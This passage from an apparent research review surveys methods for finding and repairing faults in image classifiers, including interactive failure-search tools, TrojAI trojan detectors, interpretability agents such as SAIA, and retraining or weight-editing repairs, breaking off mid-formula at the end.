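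If the user notices that people with glasses score highly and starts a group for them, the tool can retrieve similar-looking pictures whose scores have the opposite sign. In one example, the group contained mostly men. The tool retrieved women with glasses, whose scores were negative, so glasses alone could not explain the high scores.

In a study with 22 people, VLSlice helped users build coherent groups quickly. But coherence is a weak measure of success, because Johnson and colleagues found that how well a description fit a slice did not indicate whether the hypothesis was correct.

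### Is DOMINO useful or not?

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with DOMINO, which did much worse than it later did in the study by Johnson and colleagues. They took 30 phrases from each tool, covering six ImageNet classes, and measured how often two classifiers failed on new photographs that matched the phrases. Software wrote DOMINO's phrases, either by filling in a template or by captioning the pictures.

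| Source of the phrase | Failure rate, large classifier (ViT-H/14) | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| DOMINO, template | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| DOMINO, captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues summarise AdaVision's failure rates as two to three times DOMINO's, but the ratio is higher for the large classifier. Users found their phrases by testing only the large classifier, so the ResNet-50 results show that many of the same weaknesses occur in a different network.

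The figures for DOMINO exclude phrases that made no sense or did not mention the class, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". These made up about 62% of the template phrases and 33% of the captions. Even a sensible caption could miss the cause of the failures. For example, the large classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

DOMINO's phrases raised the failure rate by 5 to 10 points over the class name alone. On average, they would have fallen well short of the 20-point threshold that 73% of people's hypotheses about DOMINO's slices passed. The most obvious reason is that people wrote those hypotheses, and a person is unlikely to write a phrase unrelated to the images, such as one about skiing for photos of bananas on a countertop.

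DOMINO also had far fewer errors to group in the comparison with AdaVision. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and the large classifier failed on about 11% of them, which left five or six errors per class to divide into five slices. The network that Johnson and colleagues tested missed between 17% and 42% of the objects in a much larger test set.

The results are therefore fairly consistent. Automatic grouping can help when there are many errors and a person interprets the groups, but it does poorly when there are few errors and software writes the descriptions. AdaVision avoids the shortage of errors by searching a far larger collection, and its users can change a phrase as soon as new pictures contradict it. Some participants in the study of slices said they would have liked to retrieve more pictures to check their descriptions, as AdaVision allows. But neither study had people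 both use AdaVision and interpret DOMINO's slices for the same model, so the benefit of steering over automatic grouping remains uncertain.

Modern captioning models are much better than the ones DOMINO used, so nonsensical phrases should be less of a problem. But better captions would not fix slices that contain too few errors or leave out the successes.

### What have newer interactive tools added?

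Several newer tools combine automatic grouping with a search that the user can steer. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked six engineers and researchers who worked on driver-assistance systems to examine object detectors. Their tool groups the errors, describes each group in words, and lets the user define new groups by typing a phrase or selecting an area on a map of the errors. One expert selected a dense area that the algorithm had not treated as a group and found that many of its pictures showed people with horses.

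Another expert suspected that snow made the detector miss cars. He typed a phrase about cars in snow and adjusted a slider until the group contained eight missed cars and five false detections. The tool reported a recall of 0.27, meaning that the detector had found 27% of the cars in the group, compared with about 78% in all the test pictures.

This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because the phrase search covered only errors. The tool added a correct detection only if its embedding was close to one of those errors, and the reported figures imply that it added three. A group built this way will have low recall almost regardless of whether snow matters. A fair test would be to collect pictures of cars in snow without looking at the detector's answers, then count how many of the cars the detector found.

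The tool's descriptions could also mislead. According to the description of one group of dogs, the detector went wrong because it mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that those objects were hiding part of the dog. The experts liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure how many of the experts' conclusions were correct.

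In *GH-ESD* (2025), users discuss possible failure patterns with a chatbot and submit the ones they find most promising. The tool then finds matching examples and tests statistically whether the model does worse on them.

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people steer the model instead of the search. The tool splits CLIP's embedding of a picture into many components, each with a short description such as "woman". The user can multiply a component's activation by 1 + m, so m = −1 switches the component off and m = 1 doubles it. If switching off "woman" changes the predicted job from "nurse" to "doctor", the component affected the prediction for that picture.

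Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigated two known faults. Seven recognised that the model was relying on words written in a picture over what the picture showed, and all eight recognised a gender bias in predicted occupations. They saw the correct labels, and both faults were fairly obvious in the examples. Participants also examined the components before they were allowed to change them, so practice may explain some of their progress.

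All eight participants corrected the predictions, sometimes without identifying the fault or the responsible component. A user can switch off components until the label changes without understanding why it changed. Correcting the prediction for one picture is also little evidence that the model will classify others correctly, and participants worried about side effects.

### Has anyone tested interactive searches for trojans?

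None of the faults in these studies was a planted trojan. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) ran a small user study with trojaned classifiers in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, but it involved synthetic images rather than a search through photographs.

The tool optimises pictures to fool the classifier. To keep the changes from looking like static, it adds random noise to many copies of a picture, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Faint static rarely survives this, so the optimiser has to make larger and more visible changes. In a trojaned classifier, these often include blotches in the trigger's colours. The user picks a suspicious blotch, crops it or makes a square of the same colour, and pastes the result onto other pictures to see whether the classifier's labels change.

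Fifteen people with a computer science background took part, in three groups of five. They saw ten classifiers labelled as trojaned or clean, then judged which of 50 others were trojaned. All the classifiers came from the TrojAI programme.

| What the group used | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Interactive tool with noise and denoising | 89% |
| Interactive tool with ordinary adversarial examples | 68% |
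| Saliency maps of clean pictures | 52% |

The 52% is about chance, as expected for maps of pictures that do not contain the trigger. With the full tool, the patches people made changed the labels of 97% of pictures in trojaned classifiers and caused errors on only 6% in clean ones. The difference is large enough for a user to tell the two kinds of classifier apart by testing a patch. Patches cropped at random from the same synthetic images worked only 8% of the time in trojaned classifiers, so the person's choice of region mattered.

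Sun and colleagues argue that keeping a person involved is also safer, because an attacker could design a trigger to evade software that picks out suspicious regions. This doesn't rule out using software to choose the regions in this study, since a program could crop and test every region.

The study does not isolate the benefit of interaction, because both groups that saw synthetic images could also test patches. A group that saw the denoised images but could not test anything would have provided the missing comparison. Each group also had only five people, so one or two skilled participants could have shifted its average considerably.

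The task was also easier than naming a fork or a smiley as the trigger, because all the triggers were coloured polygons and participants only had to decide whether a trojan was present. In a separate test on ImageNet pictures, one of the researchers' own patches worked on 89% of pictures, compared with 73% for the original trigger, but looked quite different from it. As with Neural Cleanse, a patch that works may not show people which sticker to look out for.

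No comparable study exists for concept-based tools. Nicolson and colleagues left a study of interactive debugging with TextCAVs to future work. They succeeded with the four secret triggers, but they had developed the tool themselves, so their result doesn't show whether other people could do the same or how much the interaction helped.

The fork trojan roughly illustrates when a search like AdaVision's might succeed. Forks appear in about one in 1,500 ImageNet pictures, and the trojan works on 31% of those, so someone looking through ordinary pictures would see a fork labelled "cicada" about once in 4,900. If the user searched for table settings and got 20 pictures with forks, the chance of at least one such mistake would be above 99.9%, and the blended queries could then retrieve more forks. But a user who suspected a problem with cicadas would find it hard to think of searching for table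 settings. A synthesis tool could provide a clue, even if it produced only a vague metallic shape, but none of these studies tested the two kinds of tool together.

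## Can automatic detectors or AI agents replace the person?

Software can already do some parts of this work without help, though it does some better than others. For the fork trojan, an investigator has to decide that the network contains a trojan, identify the fork as the trigger, and judge that a fork should not count towards "cicada". Automatic detectors are fairly good at deciding whether a network contains a trojan, at least when they have been trained on many similar networks. Newer tools, including AI agents, can often name features that a classifier relies on, though they have been tested more on spurious features than on trojans. People still have to judge whether a feature should count, which is obvious for a fork but not for a mark on an X-ray.

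### Testing detectors on hidden networks

The largest tests of automatic detection come from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on which Reese and colleagues reported. It began in 2020 and produced 19,264 networks for images, text and other kinds of data, about half of them with trojans. In each round, the organisers kept some networks secret and released the others, along with which ones had trojans, so that teams could develop detectors.

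Each team submitted its detector as self-contained software. NIST, the US standards institute, ran it on the secret networks without internet access. The detector had to return a probability that each network contained a trojan. According to Reese and colleagues, teams with direct access to the networks might have solved some of them by hand, which would have defeated the purpose. NIST also held back another set of networks to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the main test set through repeated submissions.

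These rounds therefore tested only whether software could detect that a network contained a trojan. A detector could get a perfect score even if it reconstructed the wrong trigger or none at all.

In the image-classification round of September 2022, the networks classified traffic signs that the organisers had pasted onto background scenes. The triggers were polygons and photo filters like those on Instagram. Teams had 288 networks to learn from, and NIST tested the detectors on 216 others. A detector's AUC measures how well it ranks trojaned networks above clean ones.

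### Reading a trojan from the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a trojan in the network's weights, without running the network on any pictures. One version uses only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger has to produce the target class whatever else is in the picture, training tends to give that class's row large positive weights. Suppose the rows of a five-class network add up to 9, 10, 10, 11 and 19. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.71 for five values, so the test flags the fifth class. This version suits trojans that work on any picture, because a trojan restricted to one source class increases the row's weights less.

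Most versions instead learn from labelled examples. They summarise each network by numbers such as the mean and spread of the weights in every layer, then train a second program to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. A simple linear method worked best on the September 2022 round. It subtracted the weights of a reference network, selected the 1,000 or so weights that best separated the labelled examples, and combined them in a weighted sum. Its AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the next best detector. Another team's method, which used histograms of the weights, scored only 0.68 on the same round.

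The linear method has an advantage when all the networks began as copies of the same public model, as they typically did in the later rounds, because the same weight then has much the same role in each copy. On small digit classifiers built for another competition, which started from different random weights, the method had an AUC of 0.54, about the level of guessing. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, so that their original order no longer mattered, raised the AUC to 0.87.

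Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became less effective at detecting trojans as networks grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. They suggest that training can store a trojan in a large network as many tiny weight changes, whereas a small network needs larger changes that are easier to notice.

A detector is also more likely to rely on coincidences when the networks are large. Suppose an investigator has 20 labelled networks, ten of them trojaned, and each has 25 million weights. A weight unrelated to the trojan has about a one in 92,000 chance of being larger in all ten trojaned networks than in all ten clean ones, or smaller in all ten, so about 270 unrelated weights would separate the examples perfectly. Only more labelled networks can expose these coincidences, and large networks are expensive to train.

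In a February 2023 round on object detectors, which locate objects and label them, the linear method's AUC was only 0.52 and a method based on weight statistics reached 0.75. Size may not be the only reason, since this round also mixed several datasets and network designs. The best method that searched for triggers reached 0.93.

### Searching for triggers at scale

Trigger inversion, the method Neural Cleanse uses, searches for a small change that makes the classifier assign any picture to the target class. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach. The table gives the AUCs three groups achieved with it on image classifiers.

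| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The two stronger groups stayed close to 0.9, while the third did much worse on the same networks, so performance depends on the details of the search.

Neural Cleanse is slow because it runs a full search for every class. Purdue's K-Arm works on one class at a time and repeatedly selects which to continue with. It favours classes whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks another at random in case the true target's trigger shrinks slowly at first. In one trojaned network, the target class still had a larger trigger than many others after five rounds of the search, and only stood out later. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared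 with methods that search every class. The time saved is greater for object detectors, which have many possible boxes to attack. Older scanners needed about 50 hours per network, against a limit of ten minutes, and a later Purdue tool finished in a few hundred seconds.

A search can also settle on scattered dots or on the wrong trigger. SRI's TopoTrigger penalises patterns made of many disconnected pieces, and it runs several searches, rewarding results that differ from each other. A second program then uses the candidates' colour, shape and effectiveness to classify the network as trojaned or clean. This program also needed training on labelled networks, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in their number.

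Combining detectors also helped. For the December 2020 round, the evaluators trained a program to weigh the answers of five detectors from three teams. On the held-back networks, it gave the right answer a typical probability of 86%, compared with 79% for the best combination from a single team. Different methods evidently made different mistakes, as in the competition that Casper and colleagues ran.

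### Would the detectors work on somebody else's network?

These scores come from networks built the same way as the examples the teams had learned from. When the evaluators tested detectors from one image round on networks from another, many did poorly. For example, one team's detectors did well on the December 2020 networks but badly on those from the rounds before and after. The Purdue-led team's later submissions did better on other rounds but did not fully solve the problem.

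It is also hard to predict which networks detectors will get wrong. Detectors did worse on trojaned networks with lower accuracy in the February 2021 round, but worse on networks with higher accuracy in the September 2022 round. In the later round, detection was 87% accurate for networks with more than 15 classes and 76% accurate for those with fewer.

False alarms would be a bigger burden in practice than in the programme, where half of the networks contained trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of the networks have trojans, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only ten in 1,000 do, the detector flags nine of them along with 99 clean networks, so only one alarm in 12 is correct. Someone then has to investigate 108 networks, and a detector that outputs only a probability doesn't show them what to look for. A reconstructed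 trigger is more useful because a person can paste it onto new pictures and check whether the network's classifications change.

Trojans that are easier for detectors to find can have triggers that are hard for people to recognise. Crowd workers in the 2023 benchmark almost never recognised triggers that covered the whole picture, such as elephant skin. TrojAI's automatic detectors, however, identified whole-picture filters more easily than small polygons, and their accuracy on trojaned networks dropped by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter. The teams had labelled examples of networks with such filters, and a filter may also leave stronger traces in the network because it changes every part of the picture. A detector can use those traces without producing an image that a person could recognise.

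### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Many false alarms may come from real faults in the network that no attacker put there. The programme called these faults "natural trojans", although Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. Their example is a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If playing fields usually appear beside schools in the training data, the network may label a military base with a football pitch as a school. The pitch is a spurious feature, but anyone who knew about the link could use it just as an attacker uses a trigger.

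To look for such faults, the evaluators listed the clean networks that at least half of the teams had judged to be trojaned. The list included seven of the 50 clean networks in the first image round and 11 of 144 in the third, but only one of 108 in September 2022. In some rounds, the listed networks tended to have had stronger training against adversarial examples. A shared mistake by the detectors doesn't prove that a network has a weakness, and the evaluators did not establish that these networks had one.

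In a more direct test on the September 2022 networks, the evaluators optimised patches to make clean and trojaned networks misread traffic signs, then compared how often the patches worked. Some small patches, which covered 5–15% of the sign and were about the size of the planted polygons, worked more than 80% of the time in trojaned networks. Where the sign's class had a planted trigger, the search often rediscovered it, as 73% of these highly effective patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger and most looked similar to it.

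Once the evaluators set those patches aside, clean and trojaned networks were about equally easy to fool. Patches that worked on clean networks were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities had probably not distorted the scores in this round. This is reassuring about the programme's tests, but the planted trojans were unusually reliable. The fork trojan works on fewer than one picture in three, so reliability alone would not distinguish it from a natural weakness.

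Ex-Ray, another Purdue tool, tries to make the distinction by examining how a trigger works. For two classes, it finds the smallest group of activations that swaps the labels when exchanged between their images. If two people differed only in their noses, exchanging the noses would be enough to swap their labels. When a scanner finds a trigger that turns one class into the other, Ex-Ray checks whether the trigger acts mainly through this group. If so, it treats the trigger as a natural difference between the classes and discards the warning. Adding Ex-Ray made Neural Cleanse 25% more accurate and another scanner 17–41% more accurate.

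Such a filter helps someone who wants to know whether an attacker tampered with a network, but it could mislead someone looking for any serious fault. If a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, snow is a natural difference by Ex-Ray's definition. The tool would probably dismiss the feature that Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people to find.

The evaluators also tried searching for spurious features directly. They trained a classifier on satellite pictures, then compared its error rates under different conditions, such as more or less cloud. If it makes mistakes on a proportion p of n pictures under one condition and p′ of n′ pictures under the other, and p* is the overall error rate, the score is

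z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

With 40 errors in 100 cloudy pictures and 20 in 100 clear ones, the pooled error rate p* is 0.3 and z is 3.1. A difference this large would rarely happen by chance. For military facilities, comparing the error rate on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rate at other times gave a z of 14.3.

That difference is too large to be due to chance, even though the evaluators reported the most extreme of the 288 time windows they tried for each class. Still, it does not show that the hour, or the light at that hour, was the cause. The calculation assumes that the time of day is unrelated to everything else about the scene, but satellite pictures taken at a particular hour may come mostly from certain places. The method is also limited to testing conditions that somebody recorded.

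### Tools that name the features

Two recent methods try to discover the relevant features without such a list. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) describes a system that writes a report on what a classifier responds to. A small language model, BERT, fills in the blanks in a sentence, a diffusion model draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. DEXTER then traces the gradient of the score back to adjustable numbers placed in front of the sentence, which influence the words BERT fills in.

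The gradient is weak after passing through so many steps. DEXTER therefore records each word's average performance and also adjusts the same numbers to make BERT, which stays fixed, more likely to choose the best word. After the search, one model captions the successful pictures and another turns the captions into a report. The process needs only the classifier, with no training data or labels.

Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to compare pictures from DEXTER and an earlier tool with heatmaps of the regions that mattered to a classifier. The workers judged whether the pictures matched the heatmaps in shape, colour and texture, in meaning and context, or not at all. They judged that DEXTER's pictures matched more often in meaning and less often in appearance than the earlier tool's, and that fewer of them had no match. The study measured how well the pictures agreed with another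 explanation, but the workers did not have to find a fault, so it cannot show whether DEXTER's reports would help a person find one.

Like the pictures, the reports may include features that came from the generator instead of the classifier. Running DEXTER on a comparable classifier without the suspected fault would show how often this happens.

The other method examines the network's internal calculations. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) study vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from them over many layers. They train a second model to reproduce these layers' calculations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The result is a concept circuit, a diagram showing which features strengthen which others in the steps that lead to a label. For a picture of a school bus, early features stood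 for colours and textures, later ones for wheels and windows, and the last for the bus.

Many features that never occur together appear connected if you look only at the weights, so Chen and colleagues multiply the strength of each connection by the share of cases in which both features are active. A connection of strength 5 between features that coincide 1% of the time counts for 0.05, while a connection of strength 1 counts for 0.2 if the features coincide 20% of the time. To check that the result reflects what the network does, they switched off the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the features by the unadjusted weights, and did not fall when they switched off random features.

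The method then flags possible shortcuts by comparing how strong a connection is with how often its two features occur together. This requires no human labels and could reveal features nobody had thought of. A person still has to look at the pictures that activate a feature to see what it represents, and a statistical rule cannot determine whether the connection is reasonable. The method also works poorly for triggers missing from the available pictures. For example, if the feature for a smiley sticker is never active, its connection to "bullfrog" is multiplied by zero.

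### Agents that run their own experiments

AI agents can now test a suspected feature on new pictures, as a person would. MAIA, an agent from 2024, uses a model that accepts pictures and text to plan experiments on a network and interpret the results. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, SAIA, that also checks its own conclusions.

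SAIA can look up the pictures that score highest for a class, generate or edit pictures, and measure how the scores change. Once it has a hypothesis, a separate language model writes prompts for two groups of pictures of the same object, one with the suspected feature and one without. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational surroundings. The highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bears, so it revised the explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

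Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with known faults. They built each model by combining an object detector with a second program that lowered the score if some attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, was missing, rather than by training the fault into a network. This made the right answer certain, but a real network may represent a fault less cleanly.

SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better than those of an agent like MAIA, and better than the best of ten attempts by such agents. This comparison somewhat favors SAIA, because the final test was much like the one it had used to revise its answers. In a more independent test, a language model that had been told the planted fault chose between SAIA's description and a competitor's. When the dependence was strong, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no preference.

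The two agents differed more on faults with two parts. Five models gave a full score only if two attributes were both present, such as a wooden bench and a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of these models, and the MAIA-like agent did so in none. Five other models gave a full score if either attribute was present. SAIA found both attributes in only one of these, probably because it stopped searching once it had a good explanation. A person checking a classifier should therefore not assume that the first fault an agent finds is the only one.

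SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by late-2026 standards, so a current agent would probably do better. But better reasoning would not remove every limitation. SAIA did worse on unexpected dependences, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors interfered. An agent might have the same difficulty with a trojan that makes a fork produce the label "cicada", because that dependence is also highly unexpected.

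The self-check is also the wrong experiment for a trojan. It would compare cicadas beside forks with cicadas alone, and the network should label both groups "cicada". The trojan shows up when the fork is in a picture of something else. An agent like SAIA, which already writes and runs its own tests, could easily try that if it had a reason to test forks. A synthesis tool might suggest forks, so combining it with SAIA looks like a natural next step.

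### Deciding whether a feature should count

SAIA also examined models with no planted faults. It reported that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector tested on driving tasks, relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Li and colleagues say the tool is meant to reveal such dependences, not to assess whether they are harmful.

That assessment depends on how somebody plans to use the model, which no analysis of the weights can reveal. A classroom may be a good clue in a stock-photo search engine, where the user probably wants a picture of a teacher at work, but it is a poor clue in a system that has to tell teachers from parents at a school. A car that notices pedestrians mainly at crosswalks is dangerous because people also cross elsewhere.

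A language model can help with the easier cases. Canizales and colleagues used one to judge whether concepts were relevant to a label, and a current model could easily tell that a fork is irrelevant to cicadas. If the developers write down the classifier's purpose and where it will be used, an agent could compare each dependence with that description and list the doubtful ones first. But someone has to decide what the description should include. For it to cover the tag on a hand X-ray, that person must know that the tag identifies a hospital and that the classifier will have to work at other hospitals too.

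## Can the fault be repaired once it is found?

Developers can often weaken a known fault greatly, but they cannot yet be sure they have removed a trojan completely. If they have traced false "cicada" labels to forks, they could retrain the network on correctly labelled pictures of forks, remove the concept "fork" from its calculations, or edit the weights through which a fork raises the "cicada" score. Any of these repairs can leave part of the fault behind or impair the network in other ways.

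### Retraining on the failures

Gao and colleagues used failures found with AdaVision to retrain the large ImageNet classifier that people had tested. They took 20 pictures from each of 30 groups, such as lemons beside tea, and fine-tuned the network on these 600 correctly labeled pictures. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary web pictures of the same six classes.

| Accuracy on | Before | After ordinary pictures | After pictures from the failure groups |
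|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the failure groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six classes on five shifted test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

Accuracy on the failure groups rose by 18.6 points with no loss on ImageNet. But training on the ordinary pictures alone raised it by 9.9 points, so about half of the improvement may have come from more training on web pictures. On the shifted test sets, which show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms such as sketches, the ordinary pictures account for 4.1 points of the 6-point gain.

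The network could have stopped labelling lemons beside tea "consomme" by never giving that answer, even for real consomme. To check for this, Gao and colleagues tested it on control groups, consisting of consomme pictures and 18 similar sets, and accuracy did not fall. However, they carried out only one round of repair and warn that smaller networks may forget more of what they had learned.

### Removing a concept

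A concept bottleneck model computes its label from concept scores, so a user can delete an unwanted concept directly. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* shows why this is often not enough to repair the model.

Six users marked spurious concepts in two kinds of network. PIP-Net's concepts are patches of training pictures, and Post-hoc CBM's are phrases that CLIP scores. Both datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift, have a known spurious link. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which for Waterbirds is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

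| Network and data | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts made Post-hoc CBM worse. It had only 10 to 30 concepts and had probably relied on backgrounds instead of the useful ones, so deletion left it with little basis for classifying images. After ordinary retraining, the fault returned with a different background. The top concepts for land birds had included "forest" and "tree" before retraining, and included "bamboo" afterwards.

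CBDebug, the method that the paper introduces, tries to stop this by changing the training data. It scores every training picture on the concepts that the user marked, then weights the pictures so that those scores no longer predict the label. To find the weights, it makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled and trains a small classifier to tell the copy from the original. The weight of a picture is

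u = η/(1 − η),

where η is the probability that the classifier gives to the shuffled copy. Suppose 90 of 100 waterbirds and 10 of 100 land birds are over water. Shuffling the labels leaves about 50 waterbirds over water. For a waterbird over water, η is 50/(50 + 90) = 0.36 and the weight is 0.56. For a waterbird over land, η is 50/(50 + 10) = 0.83 and the weight is 5. Each combination of bird and background now has a total weight of 50, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

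CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into training pictures with low weights. For example, it may add bamboo to a picture of a waterbird over water and keep the label "waterbird".

The gains in the table range from 4.8 to 26.1 points, but they are uncertain. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16.2 points, and the repaired network still misclassified about half of its worst group. When a language model marked the concepts instead, worst-group accuracy on the same data reached 58.3%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

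The user has to mark a concept as unwanted for every class at once. This works for backgrounds but not for features such as flowers, which are spurious for "monarch butterfly" but essential for "daisy".

### Letting a teacher judge edited pictures

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) describes another method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which does not require anyone to name the spurious feature. For each image, a generator searches for a small, realistic change that switches the network's label. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too.

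Suppose a network that should recognise smiles relies on a bold watermark. To change the network's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator may darken the watermark and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the method adds the edited picture to the training set with the label "not smiling". If the generator had drawn a smile, the teacher would have agreed with the new label and the method would have discarded the picture.

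The rejected edits supply combinations that the original data lacked, so the method can work even when every smiling person has a bold watermark. As the network improves, the generator has to change the mouth to switch the label, and the teacher accepts more of its edits. The developer can use the share of accepted edits to decide when to stop.

In most of the tests, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious link. A developer who had such data could just use the second network, so these results show what the method can do with a reliable teacher, not how well it would work with human teachers. A person acted as teacher only for artificial pictures of squares. The person's feedback improved the original network, but less than the second network's feedback did. Random feedback reduced the network's accuracy to chance, which is good evidence that the teacher's judgements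 mattered and not just the extra pictures.

Human feedback would also take time. A later test of CFKD used four edited versions of each of 1,000 pictures. At three seconds per edit, a person would need more than three hours to judge them all, and a pathologist would have to judge edited images of tissue samples.

### Which repairs held up in a wider comparison?

That later test is part of a study by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared CFKD with four other methods:

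- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.
- **P-ClArC** computes a concept activation vector v for the spurious feature. It then moves every picture's activations to the same position along v, the average for pictures without the feature.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty on (∇h(a) · v)², the square of the sensitivity that TCAV measures.

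The spurious features were the background of a square, a watermark on smiling faces, gender in a test of blond hair, a hospital's colour cast on tissue samples, and the size of ovarian follicles. Each dataset except the follicle one had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the pictures in each class fitted the spurious pattern. In the asymmetric version, 98% fitted it in one class, and the feature was evenly split in the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

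| Data | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
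| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Most repairs helped, and the three explanation-based methods usually did better than DFR and Group DRO. CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four.

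The study is weaker confirmation of CFKD than its title suggests. Delzer and Bender also worked on the 2025 paper, and CFKD's average accuracies on the four symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical in both papers. The new evidence comes from the four asymmetric datasets, where CFKD came first on two, second on one, and failed on the tissue samples. Delzer and Bender could not explain the failure, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited tissue looked right.

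The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. It had to reuse pictures from the original training set, usually eight per group, and the network had already memorised most of them. With no errors to correct, retraining changed little. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 pictures per group, it had the highest worst-group accuracy.

All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which pictures contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, a tool that groups pictures by their saliency maps, but it didn't produce usable ones for four of the nine datasets. Even where SpRAy worked, they usually had to pick out the groups by eye. In one case it grouped tissue samples by a black bar across the picture instead of by hospital. That grouping couldn't be used to repair the planned fault, but it revealed another feature that the network might be relying on.

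The other problem was choosing among settings for a repair. Outside the follicle data, each rare group had only two validation pictures. A badly repaired network that is right on 30% of such a group still has a 9% chance of getting both pictures right. If somebody tries 50 settings this bad, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets both pictures right. The follicle data had more validation pictures, but choosing was still difficult. The P-ClArC setting that looked best on those pictures had an average accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while computing the concept vector differently would have given 81.1%.

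### Editing the weights

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to repair trojans and spurious features. The user supplies a picture that contains the unwanted feature and a copy with the feature removed. The method then edits the classifier's weights so that the original picture produces activations like those of the cleaned copy.

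It treats a layer as a kind of lookup table, in which an input pattern k (the key) produces an output v = Wk (the value). To give the trigger's key k* a new value, it changes the weights W to

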